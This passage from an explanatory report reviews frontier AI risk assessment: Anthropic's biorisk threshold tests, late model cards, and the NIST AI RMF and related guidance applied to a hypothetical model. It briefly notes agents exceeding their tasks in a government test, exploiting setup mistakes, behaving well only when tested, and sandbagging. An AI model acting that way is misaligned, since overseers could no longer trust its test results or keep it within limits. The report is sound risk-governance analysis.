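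For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on two research scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Both appear to be harmless substitutes for weapons research. Graders then scored the participants' reports. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card contain evidence on both sides.

The model saved the participants time. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. If participants had 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But the graders' and participants' opinions are weaker evidence than a randomized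 trial.

The work was poor, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic described the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 because a specialist's value lies largely in that judgment.

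Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement crossed the threshold. But he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have triggered it, and he doubts that tests like these would catch a step change in advance. Scores rise a little with each model, and each time the company decides they are still too low to trigger the threshold, but one day somebody may find a way around the weaknesses that have kept the models below it.

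Anthropic could easily address the complaint about scores by announcing before testing what would count as strong evidence for CB-2, such as a feasibility score of 5. The doubt about step changes is harder to answer, because a test with 32 people shows what they could do with the tools they had that week, while an attacker can keep trying new methods for months. The teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic notes were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. Better software might therefore raise the scores without any change to the model.

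An independent review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found the same dependence on human judgment in September's decision. The case relied mostly on models failing to show expert-level judgment in exercises with people. These exercises are too slow to repeat on every version of a model. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last added an automated test for CB-2 in May, with Claude Opus 4.8.

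*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* traces part of the problem to the use of a single final threshold. As long as a model lacks one ability, the evidence favors "not crossed", however much its other abilities have improved. With warning levels in between, partial evidence would lead to extra precautions, and the company would have to justify not taking them. Suppose Anthropic had set a warning level at 12 working days saved. The rise from 8.4 to 15 would then have led to a response, such as a larger trial, even though the model was still below CB-2. The paper concedes that the proposal would still require judgment, and a company could also move a warning level. But outsiders could see how close a model was to the threshold, which they can't learn from a series of "not crossed" verdicts.

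A wrong verdict on CB-2 would be less dangerous if the safeguards worked. Fable has filters for biology, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organizations can use the less restricted version. But the August risk report disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' exchanges with its models over 11 months (according to Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from February. It deserves credit for publishing the lapse, but its earlier account of the safeguards was incomplete.

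### Late and missing cards

Even a weak model card gives outsiders something to check, but some models have been released without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. That is a poor reason for waiting, because the public could already use the model and any harm it could do was already possible. Outside experts later complained that the card contained too little about safety testing.

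OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. This argument has some merit, since a model weaker than its predecessors probably adds little risk. But outsiders had to accept OpenAI's view of where the frontier lies, when a one-page comparison with an earlier model would have let them check. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a card for it about six weeks later, in August.

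Since then, California has begun to require large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. A card published on time can therefore report an alarming result without committing the company to act on it.

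## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST, a government agency, wrote the AI RMF, whereas each developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. Congress called for the AI RMF in a 2020 law, and NIST held three workshops and took public comment on two drafts before publishing version 1.0. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organizations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Both a bank that buys a credit-scoring program and the developer of a frontier model can follow it.

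The framework is voluntary and has no licensing requirements, inspections or penalties. NIST also postponed evaluating its effectiveness, but promised to develop ways to measure whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy.

NIST defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. Pre-deployment assessments use a narrower definition, focused on safety. A hospital applying the AI RMF to a diagnostic tool would consider the illnesses the tool catches early as well as those it misses.

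### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics that an organization should consider. The example questions below concern Model M.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it. | Does Model M find real flaws, or mostly raise false alarms? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | Could a repair it suggests shut down hospital equipment? |
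| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them. | Could a thief copy the weights? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get suitable information about the system and the decisions behind it. | Can a customer find out who approved the release? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it works and what its output means. | Can a programmer learn why it flagged a line of code? |
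| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data. | Might it reveal patient records that it comes across? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organization deals with harmful bias and discrimination. | Does it work as well for a small clinic with old software? |

Validity and reliability are the foundation for the other characteristics, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in other ways. The characteristics can conflict. For example, some techniques that protect privacy make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST does not rank the seven characteristics, but it wants organizations to settle such conflicts openly and give their reasons.

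NIST considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. If Model M did well on six of the characteristics but anyone could steal its weights, it would still be untrustworthy.

### The four functions

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets up policies, roles and a culture for dealing with risk. Under Map, it works out how people will use the system and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks, and under Manage it decides what to do about them. Most users would start with Govern, which applies throughout, then go on to Map and repeat the functions as the system changes.

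The functions have 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories. The table summarizes each category, with its number of subcategories in brackets.

| Category | What the organization should have in place |
|---|---|
| Govern 1 (7) | Policies on legal duties, risk levels, monitoring, an inventory of systems and the safe retirement of old ones |
| Govern 2 (3) | Clear roles, staff training, and executives who take responsibility for risk decisions |
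| Govern 3 (2) | Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility; defined roles in human oversight |
| Govern 4 (3) | A safety-first culture, written records of risks, and practices for testing and sharing information |
| Govern 5 (2) | Ways to collect and use feedback from outside the development team |
| Govern 6 (2) | Policies for other companies' software and data, and backup plans in case these fail |
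| Map 1 (6) | A record of the system's purpose, users, setting and requirements, and of the organization's risk tolerance |
| Map 2 (3) | A description of the system's tasks, methods and limits, and of how to test it scientifically |
| Map 3 (5) | An account of benefits, costs, intended scope, operators' skills and human oversight |
| Map 4 (2) | A list of the risks and controls for each component, including those from other companies |
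| Map 5 (2) | The likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and regular contact with people who can report impacts |
| Measure 1 (3) | Suitable ways to measure risks, and assessors who did not build the system |
| Measure 2 (13) | Tests of the trustworthy characteristics, of environmental impact and of the testing methods themselves |
| Measure 3 (3) | Ways to track risks over time, including those that are hard to measure |
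| Measure 4 (3) | Checks with experts and users on whether the measurements are useful |
| Manage 1 (4) | A decision on whether to proceed, priorities among risks, responses, and a record of residual risk |
| Manage 2 (4) | Resources, a comparison with non-AI alternatives, a response to unforeseen risks, and a way to switch the system off |
| Manage 3 (2) | Monitoring of other companies' resources, including pretrained models |
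| Manage 4 (3) | Monitoring after deployment, recovery from incidents, and continual improvement |

The subcategories describe results, not methods. Map 5.1, for instance, covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Model M's developer would have to estimate how many gangs attack hospitals and how often they succeed, but NIST gives no formula for these estimates.

Several subcategories are hard to follow rigorously. Under Measure 1.1, a developer should start with the most significant risks and record any that it will not or cannot measure. That record would help outsiders, because a system card with 20 good test results may not mention a test that nobody ran. Under Measure 2.3, the developer should test the system in conditions similar to those of actual use, which is hard if the model can tell when it is being tested. NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from real-world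 results, and that an unmeasured risk may be high or low.

Other subcategories are easier to satisfy. Measure 1.3 recommends regular assessment by independent assessors, by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or by both. A company can therefore meet it with its own staff.

NIST says the 72 subcategories in the AI RMF are not a checklist and that organizations may select the ones that suit them. A company that claims to follow the framework may have applied all 72 or only ten. To evaluate the claim, readers need to know which ones the company applied and what it found.

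### The decision to deploy

A company following the framework considers more than once whether to deploy a system. After completing the Map function, it should know enough for an initial "go/no-go" decision, which can come before the system exists. It then tests the system and, under Measure 2.6, demonstrates that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Finally, under Manage 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

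If the organization proceeds, it ranks the remaining risks and decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer (for example, to an insurer) or accept each serious one. Manage 1.4 then calls for a record of the residual risk to users and to companies that build on the system. Under Govern 2.3, executives are responsible for the decision.

The framework's strongest passage on stopping work on an AI system is in its introductory part. If a system's risk is unacceptable, NIST writes, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk well enough. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Because the passage covers development as well as deployment, a company cannot satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model in the laboratory and continuing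 to train it. The passage is not one of the framework's 72 subcategories, so a company that works only from the tables listing them could miss it.

NIST also doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-ten chance both count as "present", though few people would want the same response to both.

The AI RMF sets no risk tolerance of its own. NIST tells organizations to follow any limits that already exist in law or in their industry, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. Suppose Model M would add $50 million a year in harm without safeguards. A developer that tolerates $10 million a year would fail Measure 2.6 and have to add safeguards or hold the model back, while a developer that tolerates $100 million would pass and could release the same model as it is.

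NIST had a good reason not to set a number for risk tolerance, since one limit could hardly suit both a film recommender and a surgical robot. But this allows a careless developer to satisfy Measure 2.6 by choosing a generous tolerance. Map 1.5 requires a written record of the tolerance, which a board member or auditor can dispute, but the public can do so only if the developer publishes it.

### Profiles and the Playbook

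Because version 1.0 is general, NIST expects users to adapt it through profiles. A use-case profile covers one setting, such as hiring. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models. An organization can also write a current profile of what it does and a target profile of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gap. If Model M's developer now tests its filter with single requests and wants to test it against persistent attackers, its plan should include the staff and money for that work.

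The Playbook is an online companion with suggested actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and users pick the suggestions that suit them.

NIST is still adding profiles. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the agency released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile that will guide critical infrastructure operators who use AI.

### The Generative AI Profile

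Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, and it includes the chatbots and coding agents that developers build on frontier models. NIST published its profile for this technology in July 2024, under the same main title as version 1.0. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
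2. **Confabulation:** false content that a model presents with confidence
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm or crime
4. **Data privacy:** leaks or unauthorized use of personal data
5. **Environmental impacts:** damage from the heavy use of computing power
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization:** discrimination, or output that is too uniform
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people relying on a system too much, or becoming emotionally entangled with it
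8. **Information integrity:** false or misleading content on a large scale
9. **Information security:** easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI system itself
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults who did not consent
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked

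Most of these are everyday risks for a business that uses a chatbot. The first and ninth come closest to the weapons and cyberattack scenarios in frontier developers' own policies. Loss of control is not on the list because NIST covered only risks that already had empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems.

Some of the evidence NIST cited is now old, including a 2024 finding that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5 in 2026 was less reassuring, so developers should not use the 2024 finding to argue that a current model is safe.

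#### Suggested actions before deployment

The profile suggests actions for many of the framework's subcategories and gives each action a code. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under Govern 1.3. NIST's working group on generative AI focused on four subjects, including pre-deployment testing. Several of the Govern actions resemble steps in a frontier risk assessment.

| Code | Suggested action | What Model M's developer might do |
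|---|---|---|
| GV-1.2-002 | Have a policy of evaluating risky capabilities and safeguards before deployment and afterward, both internally and externally. | Test the model's ability to write attacks, and test the filter that should block them. |
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision. | Fix the 12% limit on successful attacks before the trial. |
| GV-1.3-003 | Before developing a highly capable model, plan how to test it for weapons and hacking abilities and how to respond. | Write the plan before training begins. |
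| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. | Name the person who can shut the service down. |
| GV-2.1-004 | Involve national security professionals if the system may raise such risks. | Ask them what they know about the gangs. |
| GV-2.1-005 | Protect whistleblowers who reasonably report lawbreaking or a well-supported danger to the public. | Let staff report a faulty trial directly to the board. |
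| GV-3.2-001 | Match independent evaluations to the size of the risk. | Pay for a longer outside test if the model nears the limit. |

These actions are more useful to a frontier developer than version 1.0 alone, mainly because they address particular dangers and some apply before the model exists. They also make the passage on stopping more practical, since a company with a plan for halting is more likely to be able to do it. Under another action, GV-1.3-006, organizations reconsider their risk tolerance where "large-scale risks could occur". This condition is easier to meet than the one in version 1.0, which requires that catastrophic risks "are present". But all of these actions are still suggestions, and NIST lets developers choose the thresholds.

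The profile also describes several kinds of red-teaming. Members of the public can show how ordinary users might run into trouble, and they work best in large groups. Specialists in fields such as medicine or cybersecurity can look for dangers the public would not recognize. If specialists are scarce, they can check or improve prompts the public has written. Testers can also work with an AI system, which may cost less than using people alone. For Model M, the developer would need security experts, because a member of the public could not tell a working attack from a useless one.

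### The revision and the draft SI RMF 2.0

NIST had planned a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, but the White House prompted an earlier revision. Its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommended more than 90 federal actions, including that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST then marked version 1.0 as under revision, and a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on its website mentions the recommendation. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work.

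The instruction affects some parts of version 1.0 more than others. Govern 3 explicitly covers diversity, equity and inclusion, and Map 1.2 refers to demographic diversity. No subcategory mentions climate change by name, though Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. Misinformation appears in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity, but not in the 72 subcategories. Removing such references would not require changing Manage 1.1, Measure 2.6 or the passage on stopping.

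On December 9, 2026, NIST announced a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" as the successor to version 1.0 and invited public comment. The announcement's illustration shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage as elements of the new framework, but their subcategories could differ from those in version 1.0.

The version number suggests a substantial revision, because under the rules in version 1.0, NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and would number a minor one 1.1. A draft can change after public comment, so a developer preparing an assessment now should cite the version it used and not treat the draft as final.

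### How a voluntary framework gains legal weight

A company can become legally bound to follow voluntary guidance, or ignoring it can hurt the company's case in court. The simplest way to make the guidance binding is by contract. A hospital network or government agency buying access to Model M can require the developer to follow the AI RMF, and a developer that agrees but doesn't follow it has broken the contract. A clause that only says "follow the AI RMF" is weak because organizations using the framework may choose among its subcategories. The buyer would do better to name the results it wants, such as the record of residual risk under Manage 1.4.

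The framework can also matter in a negligence case, where an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Courts can consider published guidance and industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but neither usually settles the question. Suppose a gang uses Model M to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. If the developer never set a risk tolerance or made a documented decision to proceed, the hospital's lawyers could point out that NIST recommends both. If the developer did both, it could use its records in its defense, but the same records would hurt it if they showed that staff had predicted the attack and executives had released the model anyway.

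Some states go further and write the framework into a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Texas did this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of January 1, 2026. As passed, the act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company also substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk.

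The protection is narrow because the act mainly prohibits intentional wrongdoing, such as developing AI to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes, and the state's attorney general enforces it. The protection would not cover the hospital's negligence suit against Model M's developer. NIST could also change what Texas companies must do to qualify, without a vote in the Texas legislature, because the act refers to the latest version of the profile.

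Colorado's 2024 AI act addressed discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. As first passed, it offered a similar defense to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Legislators postponed the act before that defense took effect. A company that plans to rely on a safe harbor should therefore check both the law in force and the current version of the NIST document.

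## Applying the NIST framework to a frontier model

Suppose the developer of Model M decides to follow version 1.0 of the AI RMF before offering the model to the public. NIST doesn't prescribe the paperwork, so the developer has to choose a document for each result and a place for it in the risk assessment. This is one reasonable selection:

| Subcategory | Document | Place in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
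| Govern 2.1 | A record of who tests, who decides and who can stop the release | Opening pages |
| Govern 2.3 | A statement signed by the responsible executive | Decision |
| Map 1.1 | A description of users, uses and foreseeable misuse | Scope |
| Map 1.5 | The risk tolerance, with reasons | Thresholds |
| Map 5.1 | Scenarios with estimates of likelihood and harm | Risk analysis |
| Map 5.2 | Notes of talks with people the model could affect | Risk analysis |
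| Measure 1.1 | A test plan, and a list of risks that nobody measured | Evidence |
| Measure 1.3 | The reviewers' reports and the terms of their access | Evidence |
| Measure 2.6 | A comparison of the residual risk with the tolerance | Thresholds |
| Manage 1.1 | A memo deciding for or against release | Decision |
| Manage 1.3 | A plan for each safeguard | Safeguards |
| Manage 1.4 | A statement of residual risk for customers | Decision, and the system card |
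| Manage 2.4 | A procedure for restricting or withdrawing the model | After release |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan | After release |

NIST's draft of version 2.0 keeps the four functions, so the order of work can stay the same, although the subcategory numbers may change. None of the subcategories in the table depends on the references the White House wanted NIST to remove.

### Govern: who may stop the release

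To satisfy Govern 2.1, Model M's developer could give its head of testing the power to hold back a release for two weeks. The chief executive could overrule that decision only in writing, with a copy to the board. A chart giving every decision to the chief executive would also satisfy Govern 2.1, because NIST asks for clear roles but doesn't say how to divide power. Publishing the record would at least tell outsiders who can stop a deployment, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not work out for Google DeepMind.

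### Map: uses, misuses and affected people

Under Map 1.1, the developer describes the security staff who will use Model M to repair their own systems and the gangs who might use it to break into hospitals. The description should also include patients, although most of them will never use the model.

Talking to affected people can change the risk estimate. Suppose a hospital association explains that when an attack shuts down one hospital, ambulances go to neighboring hospitals, where the extra patients delay treatment. Counting those delays raises the estimated harm per successful attack from $50 million to $60 million, and the residual risk from $5 million to $6 million a year. That is still within the developer's tolerance of $10 million, which it should have recorded under Map 1.5 before it saw any test results.

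### Measure: tests, uncertainty and outside review

The test plan covers the trial with volunteers and the attacks on the filter. The list of unmeasured risks might include the chance that Model M attracts new criminals and the chance that it behaves well only when it detects a test.

For Measure 2.6, reporting only the $5 million estimate would be misleading, because it rises to $13.6 million, above the tolerance, if each gang tries three times. The comparison should include both results and the number of attempts each assumes. The outside reviewers' report also needs context, including what the reviewers saw and whether the developer could veto publication.

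### Manage: the decision and what follows

The memo for Manage 1.1 should record the options the developer rejected as well as the one it chose. If testers imitating a persistent gang often get past the filter, the developer could postpone the public launch and begin with hospitals whose identity it has checked.

A withdrawal procedure works best with triggers fixed in advance. More than 400 attempts a year would push the original estimate above $10 million, so police records showing that many could trigger a restriction within days. The procedure should also explain what hospitals will do if they suddenly lose the tool they use for repairs. It would not work for a model with published weights. Under the monitoring plan, staff update the Map 5.1 scenarios with new figures and repeat the comparison.

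### NIST's guidance on misuse

The AI RMF gives little guidance on how to do any of this for a model that criminals might misuse. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is much more specific. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten public safety. The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices, and for each practice NIST lists examples of documents that would show a developer had followed it.

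| Objective | Practices | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | Forecast capabilities from similar models already in use; write threat profiles; assess likelihood and impact | Before training, study how gangs use the competitor's model. |
| 2. Plan | Match expected capabilities to safeguards; plan staff, time and decisions | Decide which test result would make identity checks necessary. |
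| 3. Protect the model from theft | Estimate the risk of unauthorized access; match security to it | Require two people to approve any copying of the weights. |
| 4. Measure | Test capabilities; attack the safeguards | Give testers several days to get a working attack. |
| 5. Reduce risk before deployment | Add safeguards; assess residual risk; modify or delay deployment if necessary | Begin with vetted hospitals. |
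| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse; respond; take reports; protect outside researchers; pay bounties | Reward a researcher who reports a way past the filter. |
| 7. Disclose | Publish reports; share risk practices; report incidents | Publish the filter's results without revealing its blind spots. |

The practices address several questions that the AI RMF leaves open. If a red team can't safely attempt the real crime, NIST wants the substitute task to be at least as easy, so that a model's failure at it is evidence that the model can't commit the real crime. If the testers have less time or skill than an attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access or splitting the task into pieces.

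NIST also recommends considering a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk a developer estimates and the risk that may result. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain risks. Model M's estimate of $5 million is half its tolerance, so its margin is a factor of two, which is small for a figure that could be wrong by a factor of thousands. A margin of a factor of five would limit the estimate to $2 million, and the safeguards would have to remove 96% of the uplift instead of 80%.

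AI 800-1 covers only marginal risk, which could make a model look safer than it is. Model M's marginal risk before safeguards is only $10 million a year because of the competitor's model. The developer could report that Model M just meets the developer's tolerance with no filter, so it should also report the $50 million figure.

NIST (2025) released the second draft on January 15, 2025, citing an executive order that the government rescinded five days later. The comment period closed that March, and the second draft is still the latest version. Developers can use it as a detailed checklist, but it isn't final NIST policy. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so they need other guidance for harm that a model causes on its own.

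### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

A second document, AI 800-2, provides detail for the Measure function. NIST published the initial draft in January 2026 for the technical staff who run automated benchmarks. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The first part matters most for Model M. A low score on a benchmark of short hacking puzzles might show that the model is too weak to write a working attack, but the developer could not tell from a high score how many gangs will succeed.

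NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation, and it plans guidelines for other kinds of tests. Its November draft on uplift studies is one of these guidelines. NIST has also published AI 800-3, which uses a statistical method to measure uncertainty in the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

Princeton University researchers sent NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability matters here because an agent that succeeds at each attack one time in five has the same average score as an agent that always succeeds at the same fifth of attacks and fails at the rest. Attackers who can retry would get much more from the first agent on a difficult target.

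AI 800-2 is also still a draft, but other organizations already refer to it. A best-practice document published through Singapore's AI safety institute (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover tests of agents and lists AI 800-2 among its sources of more detail for evaluators.

### Incidents during training and testing

Before release, the main danger may come from the tests, especially when staff have turned the safeguards off. This danger is the subject of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), an article on the trade site ISSSource, highlights the document's relevance to undeployed models and models with reduced safeguards.

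The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If a gang tells Model M to attack a hospital, that is misuse, which AI 800-1 covers, but if testers ask Model M to attack a simulated hospital and it attacks a real one, that is a control incident. The nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in a British government test would probably qualify as control incidents.

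The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, and train staff to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work.
- **Respond:** preserve evidence, and stop the activity.
- **Recover:** strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

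Model M's testers would give it access only to an approved list of network addresses, on machines they discard after each run. They would also build a way to stop the model quickly and rehearse doing so. One barrier is not enough, because NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and finding such mistakes is Model M's main skill.

These practices support Manage 2.4, which covers switching a system off, but the agencies tied them to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, so a developer that wants to use them within the AI RMF has to make the connection itself. The incident response plan belongs in the assessment before internal deployment, because the test could go wrong long before anyone considers a public launch.

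Unlike the two drafts, the "Key Practices" is a published version 1.0, but it is voluntary and the agencies expect its details to change. Their future work includes scoring the severity of incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

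### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried to adapt the whole AI RMF to frontier models and other general-purpose models. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), now in version 1.1, goes through the framework's four functions and sets out nine steps as a minimum. It is not an official NIST profile.

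In the nine steps, developers:

1. review the other eight before each major decision to invest in, develop or deploy a model (Manage 1.1);
2. take responsibility for the risks they are best placed to assess or manage (Govern 2.1);
3. set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risk (Map 1.5);
4. identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects (Map 1.1);
5. ask whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1);
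6. use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1);
7. track important risks even if they can't measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2);
8. add controls throughout the model's life, such as audits and gradual release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4);
9. report the risks to people inside and outside the company (Govern 4.2).

Under the second step, Model M's developer could not leave misuse testing to a small company that builds a hospital product on the model. The small company cannot inspect the model's training or remove its refusals for a test, but the developer can. The developer also has to consider how other companies might extend the model, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

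Barrett and colleagues cover dangers, including loss of control, that NIST left out of its Generative AI Profile because it considered them speculative. They also cover sandbagging and hidden behaviors that later training may fail to remove. Their guidance also applies to models that a company keeps for its own staff. They recommend that developers who plan to publish a model's weights first release it in stages.

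In the step on thresholds, they also quote NIST's passage on stopping unsafe development, so a developer working from the nine steps will see it.

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team applied version 1.0 of the profile to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 after those models had been released. They rated how well each developer had followed each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they could not find enough information. The work shows that outsiders can apply the steps to actual models. But the team had only public documents, so a low rating may mean that a developer skipped a step, or that it did the work and published little about it.

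The trial also could not show whether following the profile makes a model safer. Testing that would require developers to use the profile while building models and researchers to compare the results. The team did a similar retrospective test for version 1.1 with newer models, but those also predate 2025, so neither test covers the agents that developers now release.

### Is the framework adequate for frontier models?

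Critics who call the AI RMF inadequate for frontier models can point to five weaknesses. Some are gaps in the framework's text, and others arise from what researchers don't yet know.

#### An unknown context of use

NIST expects an organization to describe a system's purpose, users and setting. This is easy to do for a program that reads X-rays, but Model M might search for flaws in both a hospital's records and a water company's pumps. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers of most AI risk standards had narrow systems in mind. A frontier model's abilities also depend on its prompts, its tools and the software around it, so a list of intended uses leaves out much of the risk.

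Map 1.1 does not limit a developer to intended uses. Barrett and colleagues apply it to foreseeable misuse, and they designed their profile to work even when a model's final applications are uncertain. AI 800-1 starts from attackers and what they want. These points mostly answer the criticism of NIST's wording, but nobody has a reliable way to list every misuse. A developer can reduce the problem by letting testers explore the model without a fixed list of dangers.

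#### No thresholds

The AI RMF sets no limit on a model's risk or capabilities. Defenders of the framework can reply that no single limit would suit every industry, and that NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests setting thresholds.

A frontier developer therefore needs a method for setting them. In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed one in a risk management framework, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as adapting practices from nuclear power and aviation. A company starts from the risk it will tolerate and derives two measurable limits, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. For Model M, the danger limit could be a 12% success rate at the bottleneck. If the model reaches 20%, the safeguard limit would require removing at least 80% of the uplift, which would keep the added harm within $10 million a year.

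This method fits easily under Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6, so a developer can supply the missing thresholds. Judging by Stelling and colleagues' assessment, few have done so. Companies scored low on defining a risk tolerance, under criteria based on work by Campos and colleagues.

#### A tolerance the developer chooses

A developer can derive precise thresholds from a reckless risk tolerance and follow them perfectly. Hospitals and patients would bear most of the harm from Model M, though they had no part in setting the risk tolerance.

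NIST relies on existing legal and industry limits to guide risk tolerance. This works for aircraft but helps little with frontier models, because few such limits exist for them. If a developer published its risk tolerance, a large customer could refuse to buy until the developer lowered it. But nothing in the framework requires the developer to publish or lower its tolerance, and better voluntary guidance would not fix this, because the developer could still decline to follow it.

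#### No required outside check

Internal experts who did not build the system can satisfy Measure 1.3. That may be enough for a small company with a low-risk product, and NIST wrote the framework for such companies too. For riskier systems, NIST suggests more independent evaluation in its Generative AI Profile, and "Key Practices" recommends that developers work with external auditors and evaluators.

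Applying the NIST framework to a frontier model is still optional. Barrett and colleagues do not consider their own profile sufficient, and they want mandatory standards for developers of these models and regulators with the power and resources to enforce them. In the meantime, a developer can volunteer for outside review, but it should give reviewers enough information to challenge its assessment.

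#### Measurement without a valid measure

No test can reliably show how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, and many tests of misuse are weak. NIST lists seven difficulties in AI 800-1, including how hard it is to imitate real attackers and how few methods exist for testing safeguards. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, responded to the first draft by asking NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

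The criticism is partly mistaken about the AI RMF. Under Measure 1.1, a developer can record that it cannot measure a risk, and under Measure 3.2 it should consider ways to track such risks anyway. The label SIIA wanted would be accurate, but a developer could use it as an excuse to ignore the practice. If Model M's developer cannot measure how often the model misbehaves outside tests, it should give the model less access and keep a larger margin of safety, because otherwise knowing less about the model would make its release easier to justify.

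Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of frontier risk management into three groups: lack of scientific agreement, conflict with established risk management, and failure to apply accepted methods. The lack of valid measures falls mainly in the first group, and NIST cannot fix it by rewriting the framework. The other weaknesses are easier to address, though a voluntary framework can only recommend fixes. The AI RMF is therefore useful for organizing a frontier assessment but inadequate as the only standard for deciding whether to release a model.

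### What "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" can mean

A developer could use this phrase truthfully after doing very different amounts of work:

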